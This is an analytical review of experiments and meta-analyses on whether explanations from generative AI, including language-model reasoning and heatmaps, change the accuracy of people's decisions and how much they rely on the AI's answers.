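No one seems to have pooled experiments that compare advice from generative AI with and without explanations, so there are no averages yet to compare with the 0.07 and 0.09 above. Generative AI produces text, images or code instead of choosing among fixed labels. *AutoAnalysis* has the closest pooled result. It found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations, but it measured that gain against working unaided. In randomized experiments that isolate the effect of the explanation, people usually accept more of the AI's right answers and sometimes more of its wrong ones. Accuracy changed little in most of these experiments, but it rose by 24 percentage points in a small one on law school admission questions.

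### Computed and written explanations

The two direct meta-analyses pooled mainly studies of attributions, examples, counterfactuals and rules used to explain classifiers, which are models that sort cases into fixed categories. Software usually computes these explanations from the classifier itself. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes a heatmap for puzzles in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern. The researchers covered a small square of an image and recorded how much the classifier's score for its chosen answer changed. They repeated this across the whole image and colored each area by the size of the change. The heatmap may be hard to interpret, but it is based on measurements of the model.

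Other participants saw explanations from a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers showed the model each puzzle and asked it for the best choice and three or four lines of reasoning. The model generates this reasoning the same way it generates any other text, and the reasoning may not describe how the model reached its choice.

A language model can even justify an answer that someone else supplies. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why an answer to a factual question was correct, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and it wrote a paragraph supporting each. They also observed 16 people using ChatGPT, nine of whom took its explanations as at least a partly faithful account of how it reached its answers.

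In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had one model write explanations for another model's answers. Participants said that 83% of these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 57% of the reasoning traces, the intermediate text that the answering model generated before each answer. Palod and colleagues caution that even a trace may not faithfully describe the model's computation.

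Written explanations could make mistakes harder to notice because they can sound sensible, unlike the absurd reasons the simple model gave in the radiology-report experiment. But they can also include facts and steps for the reader to check, which heatmaps usually don't provide.

Unexplained advice is also a less natural comparison for chatbots, because they usually give reasons without being asked. To create it, Kim and colleagues had to delete everything after the answer.

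### What AutoAnalysis found

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone use AI agents to repeat and extend their 2024 meta-analysis. The agents search for papers, select those that qualify and extract the results. The October 2026 release covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, be in English and report an experiment that measured how well people performed a task both unaided and with generative AI. The rules exclude simple classifiers and simulated AI, so this evidence hardly overlaps with the earlier meta-analyses.

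| | Effect sizes | Average (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 1,955 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy | 171 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

As in 2024, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The synergy estimate comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. The augmentation estimate may be too high, since gains were larger in small experiments than in large ones.

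Augmentation was greater when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). The article's text does not give the average for each group or define what the agents counted as an explanation. For explanations, it reports a difference only in augmentation, whereas for dividing the work between person and AI, it reports a difference in synergy as well.

The p-value and the confidence interval for augmentation give a rough estimate of the difference. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.04. If half of the experiments included explanations and results varied equally in both groups, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.08. The p-value of 0.002 corresponds to about 3.1 standard errors, so the difference would be about 0.25. If only a fifth of the experiments included explanations, it would be about 0.3. Both estimates are around three times Haag's average explanation effect.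 In the 2024 meta-analysis, by contrast, augmentation was almost the same with and without explanations.

### Why this does not contradict a near-zero effect

*AutoAnalysis* compares different studies, and the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Suppose generative AI improves performance by 0.8 standard deviations on one type of task and by 0.3 on another, and explanations add nothing to either. If the first type makes up 80% of the experiments with explanations but only 30% of those without, the average improvement will be 0.70 with explanations and 0.45 without. Explanations would then appear to add 0.25 only because the mix of tasks differed.

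Experiments with and without explanations probably often involve different tasks, since a chatbot that answers questions normally gives reasons and an image generator normally doesn't. Augmentation also varied with the type of data, the type of output and whether participants were crowdworkers, who gained less than others. The researchers tested each feature separately and acknowledge that this cannot isolate its contribution.

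An experiment that compared only unaided people and users of an ordinary chatbot could also qualify, although it cannot isolate the effect of explanations. An experiment that compared a chatbot's answers with and without explanations would qualify only if it also tested unaided people. Most of the experiments described below had no unaided group.

Unlike the direct estimates, *AutoAnalysis* also covers tasks other than decisions, and it includes outcomes other than accuracy, such as speed and creative quality. An explanation might help someone improve a draft even if it didn't help them choose between two answers.

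Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone call their analyses of such features exploratory. They did not correct for the number of tests, and they treat the differences as descriptive. A p-value of 0.002 would remain significant after a standard correction for up to 25 tests, so chance is less of a concern than the differences between studies.

The automation may also introduce errors. AI agents screened 15,495 records, kept 2,403 for full reading and included 420. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. A second AI, from a different model family, also checked 30 papers per stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading. The disagreements after full reading arose because it could not open the full text.

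This second AI found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose data it checked, but with a sample that small, up to about one paper in ten could still contain an error. The researchers also warn that models from different families may make the same mistakes, and they call for larger independent audits that also check how study features were coded. Random mistakes in labelling explanations would usually make the difference look smaller, but mistakes that were more common for some tasks than others could create a difference that isn't real.

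### Explanations and sources in the same experiment

The experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring what a written explanation adds. They asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw answers from a fictional language model that was right half the time. The researchers randomized whether each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

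| | Accuracy when the AI was right, % | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, % | Average of the two, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 52.6 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 |

Without sources, explanations made people 11 points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.6 points less accurate when it was wrong, so average accuracy rose by 3.2 points. With sources, explanations reduced average accuracy by 1.1 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduce reliance on wrong ones.

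People's accuracy was very low when the AI was wrong, partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer correctly. Wrong answers therefore tended to sound plausible. Without explanations or sources, people accepted 78% of the AI's wrong answers and only 67% of its right ones.

The links let people verify the answer, but people opened them in only about a quarter of the cases where they were available. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. The links may not have caused all of this difference, since more careful people may have been more likely to open them. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which chatbot users cannot take for granted.

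Some explanations contradicted the answer they were supposed to support. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally in only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so the difference could also come from the questions.

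### One-sided and two-sided explanations

Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of written explanation on difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school but usually couldn't solve the problems. They saw eight AI answers, four of them correct, and judged whether each one was right. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

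| | Right answers accepted, % | Wrong answers accepted, % | Judgments correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

The researchers' own figures do not support as sharp a distinction as they draw between two-sided explanations and other kinds. They conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Those who saw the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which the researchers say happened only with two-sided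 explanations.

All four kinds of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The gap was 6 points with the answer only, about 15 with the summary or the one-sided argument, and 21 with the trace or the two-sided explanation. Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so a difference between two groups in either column has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The two-sided explanation is worth testing again, but this experiment does not show that it is better than a trace.

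### When explanations did not raise accuracy

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more persuasive explanation changes decisions. In the study, 320 people predicted either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right on about three-quarters of the income cases and two-thirds of the student cases. Some participants saw only its prediction. The others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

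Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw none, and in an exploratory analysis, much of the increase appeared to come from cases where the AI was wrong. People took longest to decide with the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only after the full text had appeared.

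Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right. Berger and colleagues expect explanations to be most useful when people get this feedback. But each person judged only 20 cases after six practice ones, which left little time to learn. With 80 people per condition, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations between two conditions, about five times Haag's average. Its result therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

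*From Text to Trust* (2025) reports a similar result for predictions of income and reoffending. Adding analyses written by a language model to the AI's advice did not significantly change people's accuracy or how often they followed right or wrong advice. This was true whether people saw the analyses one after another or all at once.

Written reasoning may also affect people differently from highlighting. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made decisions about tutoring with AI advice that could include written reasoning, highlighting in the text, or both. Written reasoning significantly increased overreliance (p = 0.004), while highlighting had no significant effect.

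### A large gain on law school questions

The experiment with law school questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* had a very different result. Eighty university students, in four groups of 20, answered ten questions each. ChatGPT-5 was right on six of them.

| | Right advice followed, % | AI's mistakes corrected, % | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
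| Explanation by the language model | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Probability of each option | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

Of the 24-point gain from the language model's explanations, 16 points came from following more right advice and 8 from correcting more mistakes. Persuasion alone cannot explain the result, because someone who followed the AI every time would have scored 60%. The published effect size corresponds to a standardized mean difference of about 1.5, far above Haag's average of 0.09.

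A result this large needs replication. Each group had only 20 students, all from science and technology fields, and the improvement in correcting mistakes is based on four questions. The article also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of mistakes. One of them may be a copying error, so the significance of the latter result is less certain.

The same researchers found no such benefit on the visual puzzles. Among five groups of 20 people, the group without AI advice got 24.6% right, and the four groups with it got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Neither written explanations nor heatmaps significantly improved on the prediction alone. With a written explanation, people followed 84% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16% of its mistakes.

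The researchers suggest that written explanations suit law school questions because people can compare the argument directly with the question, while they have to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. But the experiments used different models and participants as well as different tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these differences.

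### More accurate models

Most of these experiments used an AI that was right only 50% to 75% of the time, partly so that people would see enough mistakes. If the AI were right 90% of the time, and people followed right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations without sources would raise accuracy by 9.4 points instead of 3.2. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people who know an AI is usually right may follow most of its advice without an explanation.

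Marusich and colleagues also gave their prompts to newer models and compared the output with the explanations participants had seen. They don't expect an experiment with newer models to give substantially different results, but say the question is worth testing. *AutoAnalysis* reads papers with GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model whose explanations these experiments tested.
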